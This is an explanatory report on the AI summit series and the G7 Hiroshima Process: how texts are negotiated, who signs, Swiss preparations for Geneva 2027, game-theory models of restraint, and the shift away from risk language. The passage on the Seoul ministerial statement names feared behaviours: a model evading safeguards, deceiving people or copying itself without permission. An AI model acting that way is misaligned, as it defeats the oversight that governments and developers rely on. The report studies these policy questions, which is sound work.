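# International AI summits and the G7 process: how they work and what they have achieved

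## What are the AI summits and the G7 process?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence (AI) with companies and researchers. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates plans to host another in 2028. The G7, an informal group of seven large industrial democracies in which the European Union (EU) also takes part, has its own program of work on advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process. Japan started it at the G7's Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and later G7 chairs have continued it.

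The AI summits and the G7 process overlap a good deal. All seven G7 countries took part at Bletchley Park, and at the Seoul summit six months later, leaders backed the G7's code of conduct for AI developers by name. Neither forum can make law, and no court can enforce the promises governments make there.

### Why governments discuss AI across borders

Developers in a handful of countries build the most capable AI models, and people nearly everywhere use them. The companies that signed safety commitments at Seoul in May 2024 give a rough idea of this concentration. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, of which nine have their headquarters in the United States and the other seven come from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The list doesn't cover every developer and includes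 only one from China, but a fuller list would probably not add many countries.

Everyone else depends on what those few countries decide. In June 2026 the US government barred non-Americans from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the most advanced models from the American developer Anthropic, citing an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic complied by suspending both models for all its customers, as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries need to "build out and diversify". This dependence gives governments a reason both to negotiate with the country where the developers are based and to build models at home.

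Harms cross borders too. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), issued at the first summit, says that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Someone in one country can use a model from a second to attack computers in a third, whose government has no authority over the developer. Many other AI harms stay within one country. If a city council uses a biased program to sort benefit claims, national courts can deal with it, and the governments at the summit accepted that their rules might differ according to national circumstances.

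The summits and the G7 also deal with standards and supply chains. A developer that sells in thirty countries may face thirty sets of tests, so leaders at Seoul asked for "interoperability" between national frameworks. In practice, this means that the rules may differ as long as a company can use the same evidence in several countries. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them with Dutch machines, and the minerals come from still other countries. The G7 leaders' texts from the 2026 Évian summit, collected in the French foreign ministry's *France's 2026 G7 Presidency* (2026), include a declaration on securing supplies of critical minerals.

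### Six terms

- A declaration is a text that governments endorse at a meeting and that creates no legal duty. Example: the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023.
- A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no court or regulator enforces. Example: the promise by 16 companies at Seoul to publish safety frameworks for their models.
- A treaty is an agreement that binds, under international law, the states that ratify it. Example: the Chemical Weapons Convention, which ministers at Seoul invoked when they discussed AI and weapons.
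- A technical standard is a published specification of how to build, test or manage a system, and its authors usually work through a standards organisation. Example: ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 specification for managing AI inside an organisation.
- A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Example: Mythos 5, in June 2026.
- Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries, here chips, data centres, models and their use. Example: the European Commission's "tech sovereignty" package of June 2026, with its plans to boost European AI.

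What falls into some of these categories changes over time. The governments at Bletchley Park defined the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a model that qualified in 2023 may fall far short of it in 2026 under the same definition. A technical standard is optional until a legislature or a large customer requires it, and a parliament can write a voluntary commitment into law.

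Neither the AI summit series nor the G7 has produced a treaty on AI, but the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up one, the Framework Convention on AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, recounts in *Hiroshima AI Process* that it asked G7 leaders in June 2025 to ratify the convention, arguing that voluntary commitments could not give enough legal clarity to protect human rights.

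### Who belongs, and what power each forum has

The AI summit series has no members and no charter. Each host picks the theme and the guests, and governments decide whether to sign each text, so the signatories change every time. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023), and New Zealand added its name almost a year later. China signed neither text at Seoul, where ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' text, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024).

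The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration has been joined by far more countries and international organisations than any other summit's. The total had reached 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

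The host of an AI summit can bring heads of government and chief executives together, but the series has little formal power beyond that. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) uses the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" three times in a few pages. Its endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel, so a government can endorse such a text without settling any dispute with the other endorsers.

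The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent the EU. Six of the seven countries first met in 1975, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until the others excluded it in 2014. According to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), the group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". One country holds the presidency each year, hosts the summit, pays for the work and decides which outsiders to invite. France held it in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027.

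The G7 has power only through its members. Leaders can assign work to their own ministers. In the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss what frontier models might mean for the financial sector. Leaders can also recruit supporters. By March 2026, according to CAIDP, 66 countries and regions had joined the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the Hiroshima Process.

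The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a permanent body in Paris with about forty member countries, most of them wealthy market democracies. Its members include every G7 country but not China or India. Its council can adopt decisions that bind members as well as non-binding recommendations. Its AI principles, first adopted in 2019, are a recommendation. The OECD cannot fine companies or inspect models. It is useful to the G7 because its staff can collect and compare information year after year while the G7 presidency rotates between countries. In March 2024 G7 ministers asked the OECD to work out how to monitor the Hiroshima code of conduct. It now runs the reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they apply the code.

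The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states, nearly every country. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations. In March 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus. The Security Council can bind every member, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such a resolution. States can also negotiate treaties through the UN, and these bind the states that ratify them.

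The UN's work on AI has so far consisted mostly of convening meetings. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, as La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced there the dates of the 2027 AI summit, which will also be held in Geneva. The forums compete somewhat for attention, but the same officials often attend them.

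### The main meetings, 2023 to 2028

| Date | Host | Official name | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Japan | G7 Hiroshima Summit | G7 Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué |
| 30 October 2023 | Japan, as G7 president | None (leaders issued the text between summits) | G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process |
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
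| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| 13–15 June 2024 | Italy | G7 Apulia Summit | Apulia G7 Leaders' Communiqué |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 16–17 June 2025 | Canada | G7 Kananaskis Summit | G7 Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity |
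| February 2026 (opened on the 16th) | India | AI Impact Summit | AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi |
| 15–17 June 2026 | France | G7 Évian Summit | Leaders' statement on balanced, durable and resilient growth, with a passage on frontier models |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | None yet |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Artificial Intelligence Summit | None yet |

The October 2023 *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* came with two attachments, a set of guiding principles and the code of conduct. Japan's foreign ministry published all three together. None of the leaders' texts from the G7's 2026 Évian summit has AI in its title.

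EU officials classified the Paris text as non-binding. When member states prepared to approve it, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) carried the label "NBI", short for non-binding instrument.

The hosts of the Geneva summit have chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as delegate for the summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will co-chair that summit before hosting its own, Sharjah 24 reported in *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026).

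### Agreement, action and effect

When a government says a summit achieved something, it may mean that the participants agreed on wording, that someone then acted, or that the world changed as a result. People easily confuse these claims, and each needs different evidence.

The commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 illustrate the difference between words, action and effect. The words are the commitments themselves, which anyone can check by reading the text and the list of companies. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models and at what point a risk becomes intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that point, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Action would be a company publishing its framework, or holding back a model because of it. Effect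 would be a difference outside the company, such as fewer successful cyberattacks than there would have been without the commitments.

It is easy to check whether a company published a safety framework, but harder to tell whether it did so because of the Seoul summit. The commitment to publish applied to companies that had "not done so already", and Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, mentioned in the UK government's announcement that OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before. OpenAI could therefore keep at least part of the promise without changing anything. The promise may well have mattered for a company that had no framework in May 2024, but showing this would require knowing what the company was already planning, or what similar companies that never signed did.

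The effect of a summit is even harder to judge, mainly because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Catastrophic misuse of AI would be rare with or without summits, so a year without any after a declaration is weak evidence that the declaration worked. Governments can also have large effects without an agreement. The United States acted alone in June 2026 when it issued an order that cut off foreign users of two frontier models.

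The same caution applies to counts of promises. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, which tracks G7 leaders' promises, counted 33 technology-related commitments from the 2024 summit and a record 70 from 2025. According to the group's *G7 France*, AI accounted for over 85% of the 2024 commitments and just over 67% of the 2025 commitments, or roughly 28 and 47. The rise may mean that leaders cared more about AI in 2025, or only that their officials divided similar intentions into more sentences. The group separately gives governments compliance scores, which rate how far they acted on a promise, but a government can score highly for something it had planned to do anyway.

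## How do these forums reach agreement, and what can an unenforced agreement do?

Officials write most of a summit declaration before the summit opens. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, EU officials sent member states the text that governments were due to adopt there. The version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is already in the past tense. It describes how participants from "XX countries" gathered in Paris and discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", with only the number of countries left to fill in. The meeting still matters, mostly because a fixed date with leaders attending forces officials to settle points they would otherwise leave open.

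### How a summit text comes about

No rule determines who hosts an AI summit. By custom, the past, current and next hosts form an informal trio, and the current host has a say in who hosts next, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026). Two Swiss government departments, UVEK (which covers communications) and EDA (foreign affairs), wrote these internal papers in 2025 and later released them on request.

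Switzerland therefore had to persuade India. Albert Rösti, the minister who heads UVEK, had expressed interest in hosting at Bletchley Park and again in Paris. Swiss officials were in touch with the Indian organisers from December 2024, helped chair the working groups for New Delhi and set aside 130,000 Swiss francs for the bid, including a stand at the Indian summit's exhibition. Other countries also wanted the 2027 summit. As late as 28 January 2026, the Swiss government could confirm only that it intended to host, with the final decision due in New Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Three weeks later, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, secured the summit in a meeting with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi.

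The host then picks a theme. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider (2026) told delegates that his government had "not yet decided about the focus". By then federal offices and outside groups had sent in more than 80 suggestions, and an AI conference and a peace foundation gathered another 55 written submissions that spring. In August the government settled on prosperity for all and the safe, responsible use of AI, two priorities to which few governments would object. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes the framework as deliberately open so that it can absorb new developments.

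Working groups do the detailed drafting. The plan for Geneva was for about five groups, each meeting online and once in person, to produce declarations or agreements before the summit begins. Governments then bargain over the wording, and the Paris text shows some of the methods they use. One is to choose a weak verb, so that signatories merely "note" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits. Another is to add an escape clause, such as "in compliance with countries frameworks", which qualifies the support for open AI models. A footnote also limits the whole text to civil uses of AI, as at previous summits, so governments didn't have to negotiate over military uses. Each of these methods makes the text easier to sign and reduces what governments commit to by signing.

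A government that still dislikes the final text can decline to sign it without blocking anyone else, as the United States and the United Kingdom did after attending the Paris summit. The host can therefore weaken the text to attract more signatories, and has some reason to, because the number of signatories is the easiest result to announce. That number can also rise after the summit, as it did with the Bletchley Declaration.

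### Preparing for Geneva

UVEK leads preparations for the June 2027 summit, and the delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, coordinates them. Her job is to recruit prominent participants and help shape the summit's focus and possible results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can join a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva".

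The Swiss summit is cheap by the standards of the series. In August 2026 the Swiss government estimated that the main event would cost around 6 million francs, while the federal departments responsible for communications and foreign affairs (UVEK and EDA) put the British summit at about 43 million. To limit the cost, the departments proposed a meeting of ministers, because including heads of government would add several million francs, mainly for security. They also planned to hold it alongside AI for Good, a UN agency's large annual conference in Geneva.

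Their draft budget from December 2025 came to 4.9 million francs before a reserve, including 375,000 for catering and 85,000 for the working groups. The last figure somewhat understates the cost of the working groups, because the officials who do most of the drafting draw their salaries from elsewhere.

About 2 million francs had to come from other parts of the federal administration or from outside, and the two departments warned that Switzerland could not host without this money. By December they had pledges of 2.5 million from cantons, companies, foundations and universities. Under the draft terms, a sponsor paying 250,000 francs or more gets a seat on a panel in the official program and six places at the core summit, which is otherwise invitation-only. The Swiss Federal Council has since promised that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcomes. Sponsors may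 well have no influence on the drafting, but a speaking slot and dinner with ministers and executives still give them access that other companies lack.

Hosts also have aims of their own. At a preparatory event in Bern in September, Rösti said the summit's main goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Some members of parliament want more, and one motion would instruct the government to use the summit to start work on a binding agreement on the severe risks of highly capable AI. The government shares some of the concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). It supports another motion, with backers in every parliamentary group, that asks for a more ambitious summit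 and enough money to fund it, according to Andrey (2026), in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*. Gerhard Andrey is a Green member of parliament and one of the people behind that motion, so his account of the government's growing enthusiasm is not neutral.

### What is lost when the host changes

The AI summit series has no permanent secretariat. After each summit, the host's team returns to other work, and no office is responsible for tracking promises or asking governments what became of them. The Paris text announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. Switzerland is not required to report on any of these at the Geneva summit, and a host that wants to be remembered will probably prefer to launch something new.

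Each new host also has to learn how the series works. Swiss officials spent more than a year doing so, partly by helping India, and the United Arab Emirates will learn by co-chairing the Geneva summit. This overlap between hosts preserves contacts and know-how, but it is less suited to follow-up because three hosts in a row may have little interest in checking one another's results.

GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) records "clear frustration" among participants in the Swiss consultation that summits produce principles and then do not implement them. It recommends a few practical results with a "credible follow-up mechanism". The respondents volunteered their views, so they don't represent the public or even the AI field. The lack of a secretariat does have advantages. Switzerland could respond to the New Delhi summit before fixing its own theme,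 and a permanent office would have needed money and a mandate acceptable to both the United States and China.

### How the G7 works

The G7 has no secretariat either, but it has a fixed membership and a yearly routine. Each leader appoints a personal representative, known as a sherpa. The sherpas meet several times a year to negotiate the leaders' texts, putting disputed phrases in square brackets until someone gives way. Ministers for finance, foreign affairs, technology and other subjects hold their own meetings and issue their own texts, which leaders can then adopt. The G7 leaves multi-year technical work, such as monitoring the Hiroshima code of conduct, to the OECD.

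All seven governments have to agree to a G7 text, so any one of them can block it. This matters most for a full communiqué, the long document in which leaders used to cover topics from trade to health. In 2017 the United States disagreed with the other six governments over climate change, so the communiqué recorded that it could not join the consensus. In 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew his support for the whole communiqué after leaving the summit in Canada.

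Canada avoided the risk in 2025 by publishing short joint statements on separate subjects, including one on AI, along with a summary in the chair's name. France similarly published nine thematic texts at Évian in 2026. Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026), citing diplomats who spoke to the Japanese agency Kyodo, reported that the organisers had dropped the communiqué during the preparations to avoid highlighting differences between the United States and its allies. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, acknowledged disagreements over climate change and the United Nations but wanted to keep the group from becoming a "6+1".

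Separate texts made agreement on AI easier, because a dispute over climate could no longer hold up a paragraph on frontier models. But they also make it harder for negotiators to trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. And when governments cannot agree on a subject, they tend to leave it out, whereas the 2017 communiqué at least recorded who disagreed and about what.

### A game about standards

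Whether an unenforced agreement holds depends largely on what a government would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, illustrates this. In the two games below, the numbers show how much each government values an outcome.

In the first game, countries A and B each choose a technical standard for testing AI models. Both gain if they choose the same one, because companies then need to run only one set of tests, but A prefers standard X and B prefers Y.

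| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
| **A chooses Y** | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

Suppose the two governments announce at a summit that they will both use X. B would have preferred Y, but it would drop from 2 to 0 if it switched alone, and A would drop from 3 to 0 if it did the same. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, so it needs no court or inspectors to enforce it.

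Even B gains a good deal from the announcement, because it gets 2 points by accepting the standard it likes less. Without the announcement, each government has to guess what the other will choose. If each picks its own favorite with probability 3/5, neither can do better by changing its odds. B, for example, expects 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 points from choosing X and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from choosing Y. The two governments then match only 48% of the time and average 1.2 points each.

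The hard part is choosing a standard before the announcement, because each side pushes for its own. A country has an advantage if it has a large market or if its companies already use a standard. Talks can drag on or fail over this choice. Once governments have agreed on a standard, a nonbinding text is enough.

### A game about restraint

In the second game, each country decides whether to hold back its most dangerous AI models until it has tested them properly, or to race ahead.

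| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | Both get 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | Both get 2 |

A and B each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, so both prefer mutual restraint. But if B holds back, A can get 4 by racing instead of 3. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both can sincerely promise restraint at a summit and each will still have a reason to break the promise the next day.

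Now suppose that a country caught breaking its promise loses 2 points, and that others detect violations with probability *p*. If the other country holds back, racing is worth 4 − 2*p* on average and holding back is worth 3, so holding back is better when *p* is more than one half. Racing yields 2.5 if others catch three violations in four, but 3.5 if they catch only one in four, in which case the promise fails. The threshold is the same if the other country races, because racing is then worth 2 − 2*p* and holding back is worth 1.

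More generally, to deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 1, the amount a country gains by cheating. A penalty of 4 would work with detection just above 25%, while a penalty of less than 1 would fail even if every violation were detected. False accusations raise the detection rate needed. If inspectors wrongly blame an honest country 20% of the time, its expected payoff is only 2.6, and inspectors must catch more than 70% of real violations to deter cheating.

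The summit declarations provide no inspectors or penalties. If governments keep a promise of restraint anyway, either something outside the text leads them to keep it, or they promised little beyond what they already wanted to do.

### What the games leave out

Loss of reputation can take the place of the missing penalty. If a government breaks its word on AI, partners may be less willing to trust it on trade or security, and if it loses 2 points as a result, the sum above comes out the same. This only works if others can tell that the government broke its word. They can see when a country fails to publish test results by the date it promised. Vague wording, such as the Paris text's promise to make AI "inclusive" and "trustworthy", makes a declaration easier to sign but leaves almost no chance of detecting a violation.

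Governments also meet repeatedly, so cheating now can bring losses later. Suppose two governments each hold back until the other races, and then race forever. A government that cheats gains 1 point in that round but loses 1 point in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. If it values each round at half the one before, the later losses add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, or exactly 1, which cancels the gain. A government that values the future more than that will keep its promise. Slow detection weakens this effect. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, a government must value each round at more than about 71% of the one before to keep its promise. The gap between AI summits has grown from about six months to sixteen. A government may also doubt that there will be a next round if it believes that the first country to build a very powerful system will hold a lasting lead.

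Domestic politics changes the payoffs. Voters, courts or a parliament may punish a government for racing, and if this lowers the value of racing by more than 1 point, the country will hold back even without foreign pressure. Opposition politicians can quote a declaration at home even though no other state can enforce it. Pressure from industry can instead make racing more attractive. If it raises the value of racing alone from 4 to 5, a penalty of 2 no longer deters cheating, even with perfect detection. An election can also bring in a government that never liked the promise.

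In both games everyone knows the payoffs, but governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. If both governments came to believe that the danger from racing would take more than 1 point off their own payoffs, restraint would be in their own interest and a promise would be almost unnecessary. If only one believed it, that country would hold back and get 1 while the other raced and got 4. Joint research on risks could therefore do more to encourage restraint than a stronger verb in the declaration, provided that governments on both sides accept the findings. Research could also suggest that the risks are smaller than governments had thought, which would make racing more attractive.

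### Are informal agreements worth having?

Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, pointed out that governments often choose informal agreements because they can reach them quickly, skip ratification and change the terms when circumstances change. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) added, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, that nonbinding agreements let states learn about a problem before they commit themselves. These explanations fit AI fairly well. The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and in February 2026 Schneider, who had chaired the negotiations, still hoped it would soon enter into force. The summit series produced two declarations over the same period.

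The best-known objection, made by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), is that states keep most of their agreements because most agreements ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. They argued that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement because it gives states more to gain by cheating. In terms of the two games, a good record on standards is almost no evidence of whether the same governments would keep a promise of restraint.

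International banking rules suggest that an unenforced agreement can lead to binding rules. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, cannot make law, yet its 1988 agreement on how much capital banks must hold became law or regulation in its member countries and many others. Andrey wants the Geneva summit to do for the riskiest AI systems what Basel does for banks. But the Basel Committee has a permanent secretariat, and its members already had legal authority over banks at home. Banks that fell short also risked losing the confidence of investors and foreign regulators. The AI summits have no secretariat, and few of the governments that attend them have comparable powers over AI developers. A Geneva declaration could help to build a similar system for AI, but the governments that sign it would have to provide the regulators and penalties themselves.

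## How did the summit agenda change from Bletchley Park to New Delhi?

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Of the 28 countries that first signed the warning, 26 also endorsed the February 2026 New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". The agenda changed gradually. In Seoul, governments added new goals and described the dangers more precisely. In Paris and New Delhi, they kept the new goals but no longer mentioned most of the dangers.

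### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Much of the later summits' agenda was already in the Bletchley Declaration, which opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities". Governments hoped AI would improve public services such as health and education, and help with food security, clean energy, biodiversity and climate. They also listed existing problems with AI, including bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content, and backed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

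The declaration was unusual because of its passage on frontier models. In the text published by the UK government, the signatories said the risks could come from people misusing a model on purpose or from a model acting against its developers' intentions. They were worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that frontier models could make disinformation worse. They agreed that part of the difficulty was that nobody fully understood what these models could do.

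The Bletchley Declaration committed governments to fairly little. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies and support an international network of safety research. The declaration gave developers of powerful models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measured dangerous capabilities. The only date it contains is 2024, when the governments planned to meet again.

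### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced two texts on consecutive days. Leaders endorsed the first, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and supported the creation of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. They hoped AI would advance human well-being and narrow digital divides, but they set no deadline and named no particular danger.

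The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries were much more specific. The group was almost the same as at Bletchley Park, without Brazil, China and Ireland but with Mexico and New Zealand. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. A laboratory can test a model for any of these behaviours, whereas the Bletchley text had mentioned "issues of control" only in general terms. The ministers did not list cyberattacks, a main concern six months earlier, among the severe risks.

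The ministers also described the benefits of AI in more practical terms. They wanted it used in public administration, welfare, manufacturing, logistics and finance, and they wanted small companies and universities to have easier access to AI resources. They encouraged developers to use low-power chips and consider their environmental footprint.

Most importantly, the ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had "signed up to developing proposals", which is somewhat stronger than the ministers' wording. Even so, outsiders could check by the summit whether any proposals existed. No other declaration in the series sets its signatories such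 a specific task.

### Paris, February 2025

The Paris statement has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, better jobs, sustainability and international coordination. It describes mostly social and economic benefits, such as higher productivity, better working conditions and digital tools that anyone can use. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform for public-interest AI. Participants also reaffirmed their commitment to use the UN to start a dialogue on AI governance and set up an independent scientific panel.

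The signatories explicitly described only one danger as a risk, AI's effect on "information integrity", meaning the spread of false or misleading content. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but left out biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. They also did not mention the risk thresholds, although ministers had hoped to have proposals ready by then. They set no new deadline, but listed later conferences where participants could follow up.

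### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris

The two governments seem to have refused for nearly opposite reasons. The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give formal reasons, so the best evidence is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry, and wanted international rules that would encourage AI development instead of strangling it. He also dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*.

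Vance's main examples were two EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the General Data Protection Regulation on privacy. His objection fits those laws much better than the Paris statement, which imposed no rules on companies. The French position was also closer to his than the US refusal to sign might suggest. Emmanuel Macron told the summit that he too wanted to cut red tape, although he thought some regulation was necessary for people to trust AI (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

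The statement's language may have been a larger obstacle. Jeni Tennison, who runs the British non-profit Connected by Data, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the refusal was unsurprising because the Trump administration rejected terms such as inclusive and equitable. The statement's title includes both "inclusive" and "sustainable", and its signatories also called for attention to gender equality. Tennison's interpretation is plausible, but it did not come from the US government.

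In July 2025 Baroness Twycross (2025), a British minister, explained why the UK had not signed the declaration. She wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the UK "agreed with much" of it, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. She pointed out that the UK had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

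Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the UK government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government may instead have objected to what the statement left out. The statement lists work on AI by the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others but does not say which of them should do what. It also covers only civil uses of AI and omits the biological and cyber risks that the UK had put on the agenda at Bletchley Park.

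Critics suspected another motive, and Tennison wondered whether the government was trying to stay on good terms with President Trump and American investors. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* quotes a spokesman for the prime minister, who denied it and said, "This isn't about the US". The official reasons match real gaps in the text, but the government may also have wanted to stay close to Washington.

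### New Delhi's seven themes

India organised its summit around seven themes, which it called chakras. In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), each theme comes with at least one project or document:

- Democratizing AI resources: a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources.
- Economic growth and social good: a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy.
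- Secure and trusted AI: a shared library of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice.
- Science: a network of institutions that use AI in research.
- Access for social empowerment: a platform for exchanging knowledge about getting AI to more people.
- Human capital: principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.
- Resilience, innovation and efficiency: principles for energy-efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure.

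Governments committed to very little under any of these headings, and the declaration sets no deadlines. In it, they repeatedly call the projects voluntary and mostly "take note" of them, without promising to join or pay for them. They agree to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty" and qualify the charter on access with a reference to national laws.

It has no list of dangers either. The closest it comes is two passages, one on AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources and one on its "potential security aspects", which governments agreed to understand better. Companies made separate voluntary commitments at the summit, including one to study how people use AI.

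As in Paris, officials had settled the wording before leaders arrived. The draft of 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final text only in small corrections to the language and in the list of endorsers.

### What entered and what disappeared

The table compares the declarations by subject, with Seoul's two texts together.

| Subject | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
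|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes, with specific behaviours | No | No |
| Biological or chemical dangers | Biotechnology | Chemical and biological weapons | No | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Not among the severe risks | No specific mention | General security of AI systems |
| False or deceptive content | Yes | Deception by models | Yes | No |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
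| Market concentration | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI's own use of energy | No | Briefly | Yes, with an observatory | Yes, within one theme |
| Jobs and skills | Barely | Retraining | Observatories on jobs | Retraining principles and a playbook |
| Access for poorer countries | Yes | Yes | Yes, the first priority | Yes, the first theme |
| National control | "National circumstances" | National frameworks | National ownership of strategies | "National sovereignty" |
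| Dated task | Meet again in 2024 | Proposals on risk thresholds before Paris | None | None |

The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration (counting "risk-based"), once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. This is a crude measure, because governments can discuss a danger without using the word, but the content of the texts shows the same decline. The later texts also dropped some social concerns. Human rights appeared in the texts up to and including the Paris statement but not in the New Delhi declaration, and market concentration appeared at only one summit.

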